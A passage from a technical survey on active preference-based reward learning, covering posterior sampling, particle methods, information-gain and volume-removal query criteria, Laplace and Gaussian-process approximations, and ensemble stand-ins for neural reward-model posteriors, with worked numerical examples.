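The starting point of the walk is arbitrary, so programs discard the first stretch of samples, called the burn-in. The remaining samples are still not independent, because each is close to the one before. If neighbouring samples have correlation $\rho$, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance along the walk, then $N$ samples are worth about

$$N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

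independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, 1,900 samples are worth only 100.

Thinning keeps only every $k$-th sample. In this example, keeping every twentieth sample lowers the correlation between neighbours to 0.12 and leaves 95 samples, equivalent to about 74 independent ones. Thinning loses some accuracy, but it cuts the computation for scoring queries to a twentieth, because the program evaluates every kept sample on every candidate pair.

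*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives typical settings for a related problem, in which the learner chooses what to ask a person to demonstrate. Its sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the gradient of the posterior to make longer moves. It restarts from scratch at every active learning step, runs 100 warm-up iterations, collects 200 samples and usually thins them to 50. The paper also reports that variational inference gave unreliable uncertainty estimates for choosing queries.

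For a linear reward, sampling is a small part of the total computation. After 20 answers, a walk of 10,000 steps evaluates the logistic function 200,000 times, compared with 50 million times for scoring the pool. However, a computer can score many pairs at once, while the steps of a walk have to run one after another.

### One peak or several

A random walk can easily miss part of a posterior that has several separate peaks. A linear reward with a Gaussian prior avoids this problem because its posterior is log-concave: the logarithms of the prior and of each answer's logistic factor are concave, and so is their sum. For a logistic factor, the second derivative of the logarithm is

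$$\nabla^2_\theta \log\sigma(\theta\cdot\psi) = -\,\sigma(\theta\cdot\psi)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta\cdot\psi)\big)\,\psi\psi^\top,$$

which is never positive in any direction. A uniform prior over the ball works too. Its logarithm is constant inside and minus infinity outside, which is concave because the ball is a convex set. With either prior, the posterior therefore has a single peak after any set of answers, even contradictory ones. From any starting point, the walk can reach that peak without passing through a region of lower probability.

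The guarantee fails if a program fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, because the surface of a ball is not convex. Suppose there are two features, and the person prefers $A$ to $B$ but reverses the choice when the robot repeats the question. The most probable weights then give $A$ and $B$ equal rewards. These weights form a line through the centre of the ball, which meets the circle of length-1 weights at only two opposite points. If $\psi$ has length 3, the posterior density between these points drops to less than a fifth of its peak value, so a walk with small steps may stay near one peak for a long time.

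Answers from a mixture of people also give the posterior several peaks. Suppose half the answers come from people with one set of weights and half from people with another, and the robot does not know who gave which answer. Swapping the two sets then leaves every probability unchanged, so each peak has a matching peak with the sets swapped. Nonlinear rewards, including neural ones, also lose the guarantee of a single peak. Running several walks from distant starting points and comparing their samples is one way to check for missed peaks.

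### Reweighting particles

A particle method avoids a new random walk after every answer. It keeps $M$ weight vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and gives each an importance weight $\alpha_m$, initially $1/M$. After an answer $y$ to query $q$, it updates

$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_m\,P(y\mid q,\theta_m)}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,P(y\mid q,\theta_j)}.$$

Updating the particle weights after a new answer takes one likelihood evaluation per particle, however many answers came before. The EIG formula stays the same except that weighted averages replace plain ones. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses this update after drawing a fresh set of particles from its previous approximation.

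The problem is that most of the weight ends up on a few particles. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_m \alpha_m^2},$$

which is $M$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

Suppose each answer has a likelihood of 0.9 under half the particles and 0.1 under the other half, and each question divides the particles independently of the others. One answer multiplies the effective sample size by

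$$\frac{0.5^2}{\tfrac12(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)} = 0.61.$$

After ten answers, the effective sample size is $0.61^{10}$, or about 0.007, times the number of particles, so 1,000 particles have an effective sample size of about 7. With 1,024 particles, one for each possible pattern of agreement with the ten answers, the particle that agrees with every answer has 35% of the weight. The ten particles that disagree with exactly one answer together have another 39%.

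The effective sample size falls faster when the questions are more informative. A question that compares two identical trajectories leaves the particle weights unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the effective sample size at all. By Jensen's inequality, if the KL divergence of the posterior from the distribution that the $M$ particles were drawn from is $b$ bits, the effective sample size is at most about $M/2^b$. After 10 bits of learning, 1,000 particles have an effective sample size of at most about one.

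The standard remedy is resampling, which draws $M$ new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Heavy particles are likely to be copied many times, while those with negligible weight may disappear (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which uses an expert's answers to learn a causal graph, resamples whenever the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of $M$. With a threshold of one half, the particles in the example would need resampling after every second answer.

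Resampling resets the particle weights to $1/M$, so the effective sample size returns to $M$. *How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017) warns that this number is misleading because many of the new particles are copies. In the example, resampling 1,000 particles after two answers leaves only about 400 distinct ones. When a robot tracks its position with particles, random noise in its motion model separates the copies, but reward weights do not change between questions, so their copies would stay identical.

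*Causal Preference Elicitation* therefore perturbs each resampled particle with a Metropolis-Hastings step that proposes a small random edit to a graph. For reward weights, the step would add a small random vector to the weights and accept or reject the result by the same rule as before. Each step requires the likelihood of all past answers, but a few steps per particle may be enough because the particles already roughly follow the posterior. For the coffee robot, scoring the pairs takes most of the computation with either method, so running a new random walk is often simpler. Particles are more useful when each likelihood is slow to compute or when thousands of answers have accumulated.

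### Volume removal and information gain on robots

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) brought active preference queries to continuous robot trajectories. Their system keeps a log-concave distribution over reward weights and constructs new pairs of trajectories that obey the physics of the task. In simulated driving, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose queries actively or did not construct new ones. They also ran a study with real users.

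Their criterion, volume removal, gives its highest score to a query that compares a trajectory with itself. The "volume" is the integral of the posterior density before renormalising. When the two trajectories are identical, either answer halves the density everywhere and so removes half the volume, but renormalising restores the distribution the robot had before the query.

A useful pair can score lower. Suppose 55 of 100 samples favour $A$ with probability 0.95 and the other 45 favour $B$ with the same probability. The marginal probability of $A$ is then $\bar p = 0.545$. The expected volume removal is $1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2 = 0.496$, slightly less than 0.5, although the EIG is 0.71 bits.

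Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria in four simulated tasks: a linear system, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching with a robot arm. They drew 100 random reward functions, simulated noisy answers, and measured the cosine between the true weights and the sampled ones. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes when answering questions chosen this way, especially early on.

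In the user studies, 15 people answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. At the end, participants in the simulations saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the trajectory for the reward learned through information gain. This result matters most because it tests the behaviour that the questions led to.

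Volume removal has a theoretical guarantee that information gain lacks. Bıyık and Sadigh restate the guarantee that choosing questions one at a time removes at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, if it asks $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions. To guarantee 95% as much volume, it must ask three times as many questions. But comparing a trajectory with itself also removes volume and teaches the robot nothing, so the guarantee is little evidence of how fast the robot learns. Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for information gain in 2019, but wrote in their 2020 article that there is none, because information gain is not adaptive submodular. Adaptive submodularity means that no answer can make a later question more valuable than it is now.

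In the first coffee-robot example, where the robot is 90% sure that people matter most, an answer can raise the question's expected information gain. The gain is 0.21 bits at first, but rises to 0.53 bits after the less likely answer, which makes the two hypotheses equally probable.

The example also shows that a stopping rule from Bıyık and colleagues can stop too early. The rule subtracts each question's cost from its EIG and stops when no question has a positive balance. Their proof compares stopping now only with committing to a fixed number of further questions. Suppose the question above is the only one available and asking it costs 0.22 bits. Its balance is −0.01 bits, so the rule stops immediately. A robot could instead ask once and repeat the question only if the unlikely answer comes back, which happens 18% of the time. The repeated question would then have a balance of 0.31 bits,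 so the expected balance of this plan is −0.01 + 0.18 × 0.31, or about +0.05 bits.

### Aiming the samples at behaviour

Standard information gain counts uncertainty about every weight, even one that will never affect the robot's behaviour. Suppose the coffee robot learns on a table with a laptop but will work on tables without one. EIG still favours questions about the laptop if the laptop's reward weight is the most uncertain.

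Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function $f(\theta,\theta')$ that is high when two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The robot then asks the question after which two random samples from the posterior should agree most. As with the BALD form of the EIG, Bayes' rule lets the program reuse the current samples for every candidate. The score of a question is

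$$\sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[P(y\mid q,\theta)\,P(y\mid q,\theta')\,f(\theta,\theta')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[P(y\mid q,\theta)\big]}.$$

Each pair of samples counts in proportion to the probability that both would give answer $y$. With 100 samples there are 10,000 pairs. A program can compute their agreement once per round, but scoring each question still takes about 100 times as much arithmetic as the single-loop estimator. Information gain is the special case where $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability of $\theta$ after the answer.

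Ellis and colleagues tested several versions of $f$. One measures whether each reward function predicts the choices the other implies. Another compares the probabilities that the two reward functions assign to a set of trajectories from the setting where the robot will work. A third uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't affect which behaviour is best.

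In a synthetic test with 15 features, the learner asked about trajectories from one distribution and then had to evaluate trajectories from another, in which ten of the features behaved differently. Across 50 random reward functions, the first two versions beat information gain on both measures of agreement. In a feeding simulation, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and had to find the right spoon position for another, and all three versions beat information gain. The reward in this task was the negative distance to an unknown point, so the method also worked for one simple nonlinear reward.

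The third test used Reddit comments, described by features such as readability and sentiment. The learner asked about comments from a veterinary advice forum and had to judge writing in a philosophy forum. Both tested versions beat information gain again. Across the experiments, Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%. A probabilistic model supplied all the answers, about 95% of which it was tuned to give in favour of the option with the higher reward, so how much real people would gain from these questions is still untested. The designer also has to know in advance where the robot will work.

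### Starting beliefs and better options

Other researchers keep the weight sampler and improve the prior or the trajectories on offer. Bıyık and colleagues start from demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do. They model a demonstration's probability as proportional to the exponential of its reward, which keeps the posterior log-concave. In simulations that chose questions by volume removal, one demonstration and 10 questions gave weights as accurate as questions alone did after many more:

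| Task | Questions with one demonstration | Questions without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations did not always help. On the Fetch arm, three demonstrations were worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the task being hard to demonstrate well, since poor demonstrations concentrate the prior around the wrong weights.

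Merker and colleagues correct such a prior before asking any questions. They use Metropolis-Hastings to sample the weights implied by the demonstrations and fit a Gaussian to the samples. They keep the Gaussian for features that the person demonstrated carefully, flatten it for features the person neglected, and pull the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Questions about the neglected features then have higher EIG, with no change to the formula.

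The correction was tested in 20 simulated configurations, each with one or two neglected features. Compared with using the uncorrected demonstrations, the corrected prior raised the reward of the robot's preferred trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. These figures compare rewards after equal numbers of questions, so they do not directly measure how many questions the correction saves. In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior again significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions. The robot was given the correct list of neglected features in that study, but in simulation it had to detect them, and mistakes sometimes gave it a worse starting point.

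*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the samples to create the options as well as to score them. It draws weights with adaptive Metropolis, selects a varied subset, and plans the best trajectory for each weight vector in it. Two such trajectories show what the robot would do under two different beliefs about the person. It also searches for arrangements of the surroundings, such as the positions of objects on a table, in which the beliefs lead to more informative comparisons.

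With ten simulated users, the correlation between true and learned rewards under CRED passed 0.95 within 4 questions in a lunar lander task and within 10 in a tabletop task. A baseline that planned for the average of the sampled weights and added random exploration levelled off at around 0.6. In a study with 25 people who answered six questions per task, the median correlation on the tabletop task was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories in random surroundings. On a delivery route, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, and only this difference was statistically significant.

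## Gaussian approximations for logistic choice models

A learner can describe its beliefs with one Gaussian instead of many sampled weight vectors. For a linear reward under Bradley-Terry, the usual method is the Laplace approximation, which fits the Gaussian at the peak of the reward posterior. The EIG of a comparison then depends only on the mean and variance of the predicted reward difference, so the learner can score a query with a short formula. A Gaussian process extends the method to rewards that are nonlinear in the features. The approximation is least reliable after few answers or when the model treats answers as nearly certain.

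### Fitting the Gaussian

Write $x = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$ for the difference between the two trajectories' features. Give the weights a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and set $y_i = 1$ if the person chose $A$ in query $i$ and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\tfrac12\theta^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\theta + \sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(\theta\cdot x_i).$$

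Its slope and its curvature (with the sign reversed) are

$$g = -\Sigma_0^{-1}\theta + \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i, \qquad \Lambda = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

The fit has three steps:

1. Start from any weights and repeatedly add $\Lambda^{-1}g$, which is Newton's method, until the slope is zero. The result is the most probable weight vector, $\hat\theta$.
2. Compute $\Lambda$ at $\hat\theta$. This is the precision matrix of the Gaussian.
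3. Invert it to get the covariance, $S = \Lambda^{-1}$.

Each answered query adds $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the prior precision, so it increases precision only along its own feature difference. The answer $y_i$ affects the slope, and therefore $\hat\theta$, but does not appear in the curvature. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, note that this holds for every generalized linear model, including logistic regression.

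The method needs a smooth prior. Robotics researchers often use a uniform prior over a ball, but the most probable weights after one answer then lie on the ball's surface, where the slope of the posterior density is not zero.

### The formula for information gain

Under the Gaussian, the reward difference of a new query has mean $m = \hat\theta\cdot x$ and variance $v = x^\top S x$. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant. If the weights stay at $\hat\theta$, either answer adds the same term to the precision, so the fall in entropy is

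$$\tfrac12\log\det\big(\Lambda + p(1-p)\,xx^\top\big) - \tfrac12\log\det\Lambda = \tfrac12\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,v\big) \;\le\; \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,v,$$

where $p = \sigma(m)$. The equality is the matrix determinant lemma, and the two sides of the inequality nearly agree when $p(1-p)v$ is small.

The BALD form leads to the same result. When predictions vary little, the EIG is about $\mathrm{Var}(p_\theta)/(2p(1-p))$. The logistic curve has slope $p(1-p)$, so the variance of the prediction is about $p^2(1-p)^2v$, and the EIG is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)v$.

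A design is D-optimal if it maximises the determinant of the precision matrix. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) notes that EIG reduces to Bayesian D-optimality when the model is linear and Gaussian. For choices, this holds only approximately. D-optimal rankings don't depend on the units of the features, unlike rankings from A-optimal design, which minimises the total variance of the weights. Sauré and Vielma mention this invariance in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, their work on marketing questionnaires, which also ask people to choose between two options and start from a Gaussian prior over the weights.

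The factor $v$ is large when the learner is unsure how much better one option is than the other, and $p(1-p)$ is large when the person is about equally likely to choose either. A good query needs both factors to be large. Two nearly identical trajectories score close to zero because their $v$ is close to zero.

The best query may be far from an even choice. Suppose the robot's best guess is that each unit of distance from the person is worth 1 unit of reward. If two trajectories differ only by 1 unit of distance, $p$ is 0.73 and $p(1-p)x^2$ is 0.20. At 2.4 units, $p$ is 0.92 and the product peaks at 0.44. At 4 units, $p$ is 0.98 and the product falls to 0.28. A larger gap makes the answer more predictable, but up to 2.4 units the extra variance outweighs that.

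### One answer changes the next question

Suppose the coffee robot has two features, distance from the person and distance from the laptop, with independent standard normal priors on their weights. It can ask any of three queries. At first every $p$ is 0.5, and the person-only query has the highest score, so the robot asks it and the person chooses $A$.

| Query | Feature difference $x$ | Score before (nats) | $v$ before | $v$ after | $p$ after | Score after (nats) |
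|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | (2, 0) | 0.347 | 4.00 | 2.26 | 0.74 | 0.181 |
| Laptop only | (0, 1.5) | 0.223 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.223 |
| Person against laptop | (1.5, −1) | 0.297 | 3.25 | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.199 |

Each query's score is $\tfrac12\log(1+p(1-p)v)$. The most probable weight on the person's distance moves from 0 to 0.52. At that value $p(1-p)$ is 0.193, so the weight's precision rises from 1 to $1 + 0.193\times 4 = 1.77$ and its variance falls to 0.56. The variance of the laptop weight stays at 1. All three queries now have almost the same $v$, so the robot asks about the laptop because that answer is the least predictable. The covariance and the scores would be the same if the person had chosen $B$.

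Exact integration over the true posterior gives 0.17 nats for the laptop query and 0.15 for repeating the first query. The Gaussian scores are too high, but they rank the two queries correctly.

For a single query, $\tfrac12\log(1+p(1-p)v)$ and $\tfrac12p(1-p)v$ always give the same ranking, because both increase with $p(1-p)v$. They differ for batches. If the robot asked the first query twice in one batch, adding the simpler score for each copy would give 1.00 nats. The determinant gives $\tfrac12\log 3 = 0.55$ nats, less than twice the single-query value of 0.347, because the second copy partly repeats the first. Kirsch and Gal warn that the additive score ignores such overlap.

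### When the variance is large

Both scores can exceed 0.693 nats, the most that a two-way answer can provide. A program can avoid this by using the BALD form. The answer depends on the weights only through the reward difference $z$, so an average over all the weights becomes an average over one variable:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = h\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(\sigma(z))\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(m, v).$$

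A sum over a few dozen evenly spaced values of $z$ is accurate enough. The table compares this sum with the two shortcuts for evenly matched options ($m = 0$).

| $v$ | EIG by integration (nats) | $\tfrac12\log(1+p(1-p)v)$ | $\tfrac12p(1-p)v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.112 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.231 | 0.347 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.402 | 0.805 | 2.000 |

The shortcuts can also reverse a ranking. The D-optimal score ranks an even query with $m = 0$ and $v = 1$ above a lopsided one with $m = 3$ and $v = 4$, at 0.112 versus 0.083 nats, but integration gives 0.094 and 0.126 nats, so the lopsided query should rank higher. The D-optimal score uses the prediction at the most probable weights, which is 95% for $A$, while the average prediction over the Gaussian is only 87%.

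For the probit model, Houlsby and colleagues derived a formula that needs no numerical integration. With $m$ and $v$ measured in units of the response noise, and $h$ in bits,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{v+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(v+C^2)}\right), \qquad C^2 = \frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The first term is exact for a Gaussian posterior. The second uses a bell curve to approximate the entropy curve $h(\Phi(z))$ to within 0.003 bits.

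### The cost of updating and scoring

With $n$ answers and $d$ features, building $\Lambda$ takes about $nd^2$ operations and inverting it about $d^3$. After one more answer, a program can update the covariance directly:

$$S \leftarrow S - \frac{p(1-p)\,(Sx)(Sx)^\top}{1 + p(1-p)\,v}.$$

This takes about $d^2$ operations, but the terms from earlier answers are still evaluated at the old weights, so the program should refit from time to time. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes a similar method for choosing which stimuli to show a sensory neuron. Its computation also grew with the square of the number of dimensions, and in simulations the posterior variance converged to the theoretical minimum.

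Computing the variance $v$ for a new pair takes about $d^2$ operations. To score a large pool, the program can factor $S$ as $LL^\top$ and multiply each trajectory's features by $L^\top$ once. Then $v$ for any pair is the squared distance between the two transformed vectors, which takes about $d$ operations to compute. For a scoring layer with 4,096 weights, $S$ has about 17 million entries, which is small enough to make D-optimal scoring practical with language model features.

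### Gaussian-process rewards

A linear reward cannot express a preference for a medium speed over both a low and a high one unless a designer adds a feature for it. A Gaussian process avoids this limitation by putting a distribution on the reward function itself, under which the rewards of any finite set of trajectories are jointly Gaussian. The kernel $k(A,B)$ gives the covariance between the rewards of $A$ and $B$. For a linear reward, it would be $\phi(A)^\top\Sigma_0\,\phi(B)$, so the kernel replaces both the features and the prior covariance.

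In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) use a kernel that decays with the distance between feature vectors, so that similar trajectories have similar rewards. They adjust the kernel to fix the reward at zero for one reference point, because a constant added to every reward cannot be identified from comparisons.

The Laplace approximation now applies to the rewards of the trajectories the person has seen. After $N$ questions there are $2N$ of them, in a vector $f$ with prior covariance $K$. The program finds the most probable rewards $\hat f$ by maximising

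$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid f) - \tfrac12 f^\top K^{-1} f,$$

and takes the covariance to be $(K^{-1} + W)^{-1}$, where $W$ is the negative curvature of the first term. $W$ plays the same role as the sum of $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ in the linear case. The kernel extends the result to trajectories the person has not seen. For a new pair, the variance of the reward difference is

$$v = \mathrm{Var}(r(A)) + \mathrm{Var}(r(B)) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r(A), r(B)),$$

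and the EIG again needs only $m$ and $v$. Bıyık and colleagues use the probit model and adapt the formula from Houlsby and colleagues, but their printed version omits a factor of two from the noise variance in its second term. If the robot already knows that the reward difference equals one standard deviation of the response noise, the printed formula gives a gain of 0.23 bits, when the correct value is zero.

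In simulations of driving and of tossing an object, the learner answered test queries better with a Gaussian process than with a linear reward model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up within 200 questions. Choosing questions by EIG also beat choosing them at random. Each result comes from five runs, and the advantage of EIG depends on the test set. Most trajectories made from random actions are uninteresting, such as a car edging back and forth, so the researchers tested on a deliberately varied set. They report that random questions would look as good as EIG or better on a less selective test set.

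Ten people taught a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf by comparing shots. Each person privately assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot learned a reward over the speed and angle of its shot. It asked 15 questions per method, and five random questions served as a test.

| Reward model and questions | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen by EIG | 0.74 | 6.9 |
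| Gaussian process, random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen by EIG | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The differences from the first row are statistically significant. The linear model did badly because a linear function of speed and angle is highest at a corner of the allowed range, so the robot could not learn to aim at a target in the middle. The comparison with random questions is better evidence for EIG, since both learners used the same reward model.

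The method works less well with more features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) added a simulated swimming robot with ten features. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions. Choosing each question from all pairs of 1,000 trajectories took about 83 seconds. If the goal is only to find the best trajectory, the robot can fix one option as its current best estimate and search only for the other, which took 0.12 seconds.

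The fit takes time proportional to the cube of the number of answers. The *Elicitation* slides from Stanford's Machine Learning from Human Preferences course recommend Gaussian processes for up to about ten dimensions and suggest sparse versions beyond about 1,000 data points.

### Where the Gaussian fails

*Gradient-Free Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design via Interacting Particle Systems* (2025) shows that the Laplace approximation converges to the true posterior as data accumulate or, for measurements, as the noise becomes very small. For choices, low noise makes the approximation worse. A nearly noiseless choice reveals which side of a boundary the weights lie on but little about their distance from it, so the posterior is close to a Gaussian with one side cut off.

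A single weight with a standard normal prior shows the size of the error after one answer:

| Feature difference | True mean | Laplace mean | True variance | Laplace variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

In the second row, the Gaussian puts 24% of its probability on weights with the wrong sign, compared with 5% under the true posterior. It is centred too close to zero and is too narrow. Expectation propagation (EP), a slower method, adjusts a Gaussian to match the mean and variance that each answer implies. With a single answer, EP's mean and variance are exact, but its Gaussian still misses the posterior's lopsided shape.

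To check the approximation, a researcher can run a long MCMC chain on the same answers and score the same pool of queries with the single-loop estimator. The researcher can then measure how much information gain is lost by asking the query that scores highest under the Gaussian instead of the best one. Houlsby and colleagues measured this loss for a Gaussian process that classified medical data. Queries chosen with the Laplace approximation lost about 42% of the best available information gain, and queries chosen with EP lost about 7.5%. With an MCMC posterior, their bell-curve formula lost only 0.16%, so nearly all the loss came from the approximate posterior. That result comes from one data set and not a preference task, but the Laplace approximation was also among the least accurate methods on the preference task in the 2019 benchmark.

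One can check the fit with less computation by drawing reward weights from the Gaussian and giving each draw an importance weight equal to the true posterior density divided by the Gaussian density. If the effective sample size is far below the number of draws, the fit is poor.

That check can miss a second peak, because samples from the Gaussian may never land near it. The single-peak guarantee for linear rewards extends to a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, but not to neural reward models. If the posterior has several peaks, a Gaussian fitted around one of them gives almost no expected information gain for a query that would distinguish them, because one answer is nearly certain under that Gaussian.

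## Ensembles and other stand-ins for the posterior of a neural reward model

The single-loop formula needs samples from the reward posterior, and drawing them for a neural reward model usually takes too much computation. Developers instead train several networks separately, run one network repeatedly with different random units switched off, or use a sampler that varies only a small part of the network, and they treat the resulting reward functions as posterior samples. Information gain depends on how much one answer would reveal about others, and methods that predict single answers about equally well can still differ widely in their estimates of this.

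### Why developers do not sample the whole posterior

A small reward model for simulated robot control, with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, has about 5,400 weights, and a Gaussian over them needs a covariance matrix with 29 million entries. For a language model with nine billion weights, the matrix would have about $8 \times 10^{19}$ entries. MCMC needs no such matrix, but it has to run all the compared options through the network again at every step. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on random classification problems with only two inputs. MCMC with noisy gradients predicted best, but even on these small problems it took orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

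The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the reward function unchanged, so every peak has about $10^{89}$ copies in a network with one layer of 64 units. A sampler can miss these copies without harm because they all make the same predictions. It does matter if the sampler misses networks that fit the past answers equally well but rank new trajectories differently.

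### What each method samples

| Method | What a sample is | Cost | Uncertainty left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | One separately trained network | A training run for every member | Reward functions that no member happens to reach |
| Dropout | One trained network with a random set of units switched off | One training run, then one pass through the network per sample | Reward functions far from the trained network |
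| Bayesian last layer | A set of final-layer weights | One training run, then sampling over the final weights | Which features the earlier layers should compute |
| Small heads on a language model | One small scoring network | One pass through the language model, shared by all heads | The language model's own weights |
| Subspace filtering | A point in a low-dimensional slice of the weight space | A small matrix update per answer | Directions outside the slice, and other peaks |

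Ensemble members differ because they start from different random weights and usually see the data in different orders. Some developers also train each member on its own random resample of the answers. Nothing in this procedure makes the spread of the members match the posterior. If all of them extrapolate the same way, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low even where it has no data.

Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. If it stays on at prediction time, each random pattern of units gives a different reward. The developer sets the dropout rate in advance, so the switching is just as random after 1,000 answers as after ten.

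A Bayesian last layer fixes the earlier layers of the network and treats only the final weights as uncertain. The reward is then linear again, a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs, and with a Gaussian prior the posterior over the final weights has a single peak. But if the earlier layers of the coffee robot's network have discarded the tilt of the cup, no choice of final weights can recover it, so tilt has no effect on the reward in any posterior sample.

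For language models, the usual choice is a set of small heads. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a frozen Gemini Nano model. The language model turns each response into a vector once, and all ten heads score that vector. This is a simple case of an epistemic neural network. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses that term for any network with an extra random input, the epistemic index, whose effect on the output represents uncertainty that more data could remove. With separate heads, the index is the number of the head.

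Heads that learn from the same answers and the same vectors tend to become alike. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) and Dwaracherla and colleagues counter this with a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. Another remedy is to add a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each head:

$$r_k(x) = f_k(x) + g_k(x).$$

Training changes $f_k$ but not $g_k$. Suppose the fixed parts of two heads differ by 2 on both a recipe and a poem, and the person has only compared recipes. Training adjusts the two $f_k$ until they cancel the difference on recipes, but nothing in the data makes them cancel it on poems, so the heads still disagree there. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) explains that this helps because the training loss only pushes uncertainty down near the training data, so the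 initial uncertainty elsewhere has to come from the design.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) add 100 such heads, each with a prior function, to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, increasing its parameter count by well under 5%. The underlying language model also learns, but only through a separate main head. All 100 heads use the same version of it, so their spread still leaves out uncertainty about its weights.

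### From members to a score

Member $m$ of an ensemble predicts that the person will choose $A$ with probability $p_m = \sigma(r_m(A) - r_m(B))$. The program treats the members as equally probable posterior samples, so the single-loop estimate is the binary entropy $h$ of the average $p_m$ minus the average of $h(p_m)$. The same formula applies to dropout patterns, heads and final-layer samples.

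Many systems rank queries by disagreement among the ensemble members instead. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use a vote-counting rule from Christiano et al. (2017) that scores a query as $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of members that give $A$ the higher reward. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. use the variance of the probabilities $p_m$. Both papers use the name "infomax" for this rule or the pairs it selects, although the variance is not the information gain. The rules can rank the same queries differently, as four examples with five members show.

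| Query | Members' probabilities of $A$ | Vote disagreement | Variance of $p_m$ | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.55 (three), 0.45 (two) | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Confident minority | 0.95 (four), 0.05 (one) | 0.16 | 0.130 | 0.492 |
| Mild split | 0.70 (three), 0.30 (two) | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.114 |
| Unsure minority | 0.99 (four), 0.59 (one) | 0 | 0.026 | 0.177 |

Counting votes ranks the near tie above the confident minority, even though every member gives the near tie a preference probability close to 0.5 and its EIG is about 70 times smaller. The unsure minority scores zero because all five members rank $A$ higher. With five members, the vote score can take only three values, so many queries in a large pool have the same score.

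Ranking by the variance of the probabilities puts the confident minority first, as EIG does, but it puts the mild split above the unsure minority. EIG in effect divides the variance by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average prediction, so the same variance gives a higher EIG when the average is close to 0 or 1.

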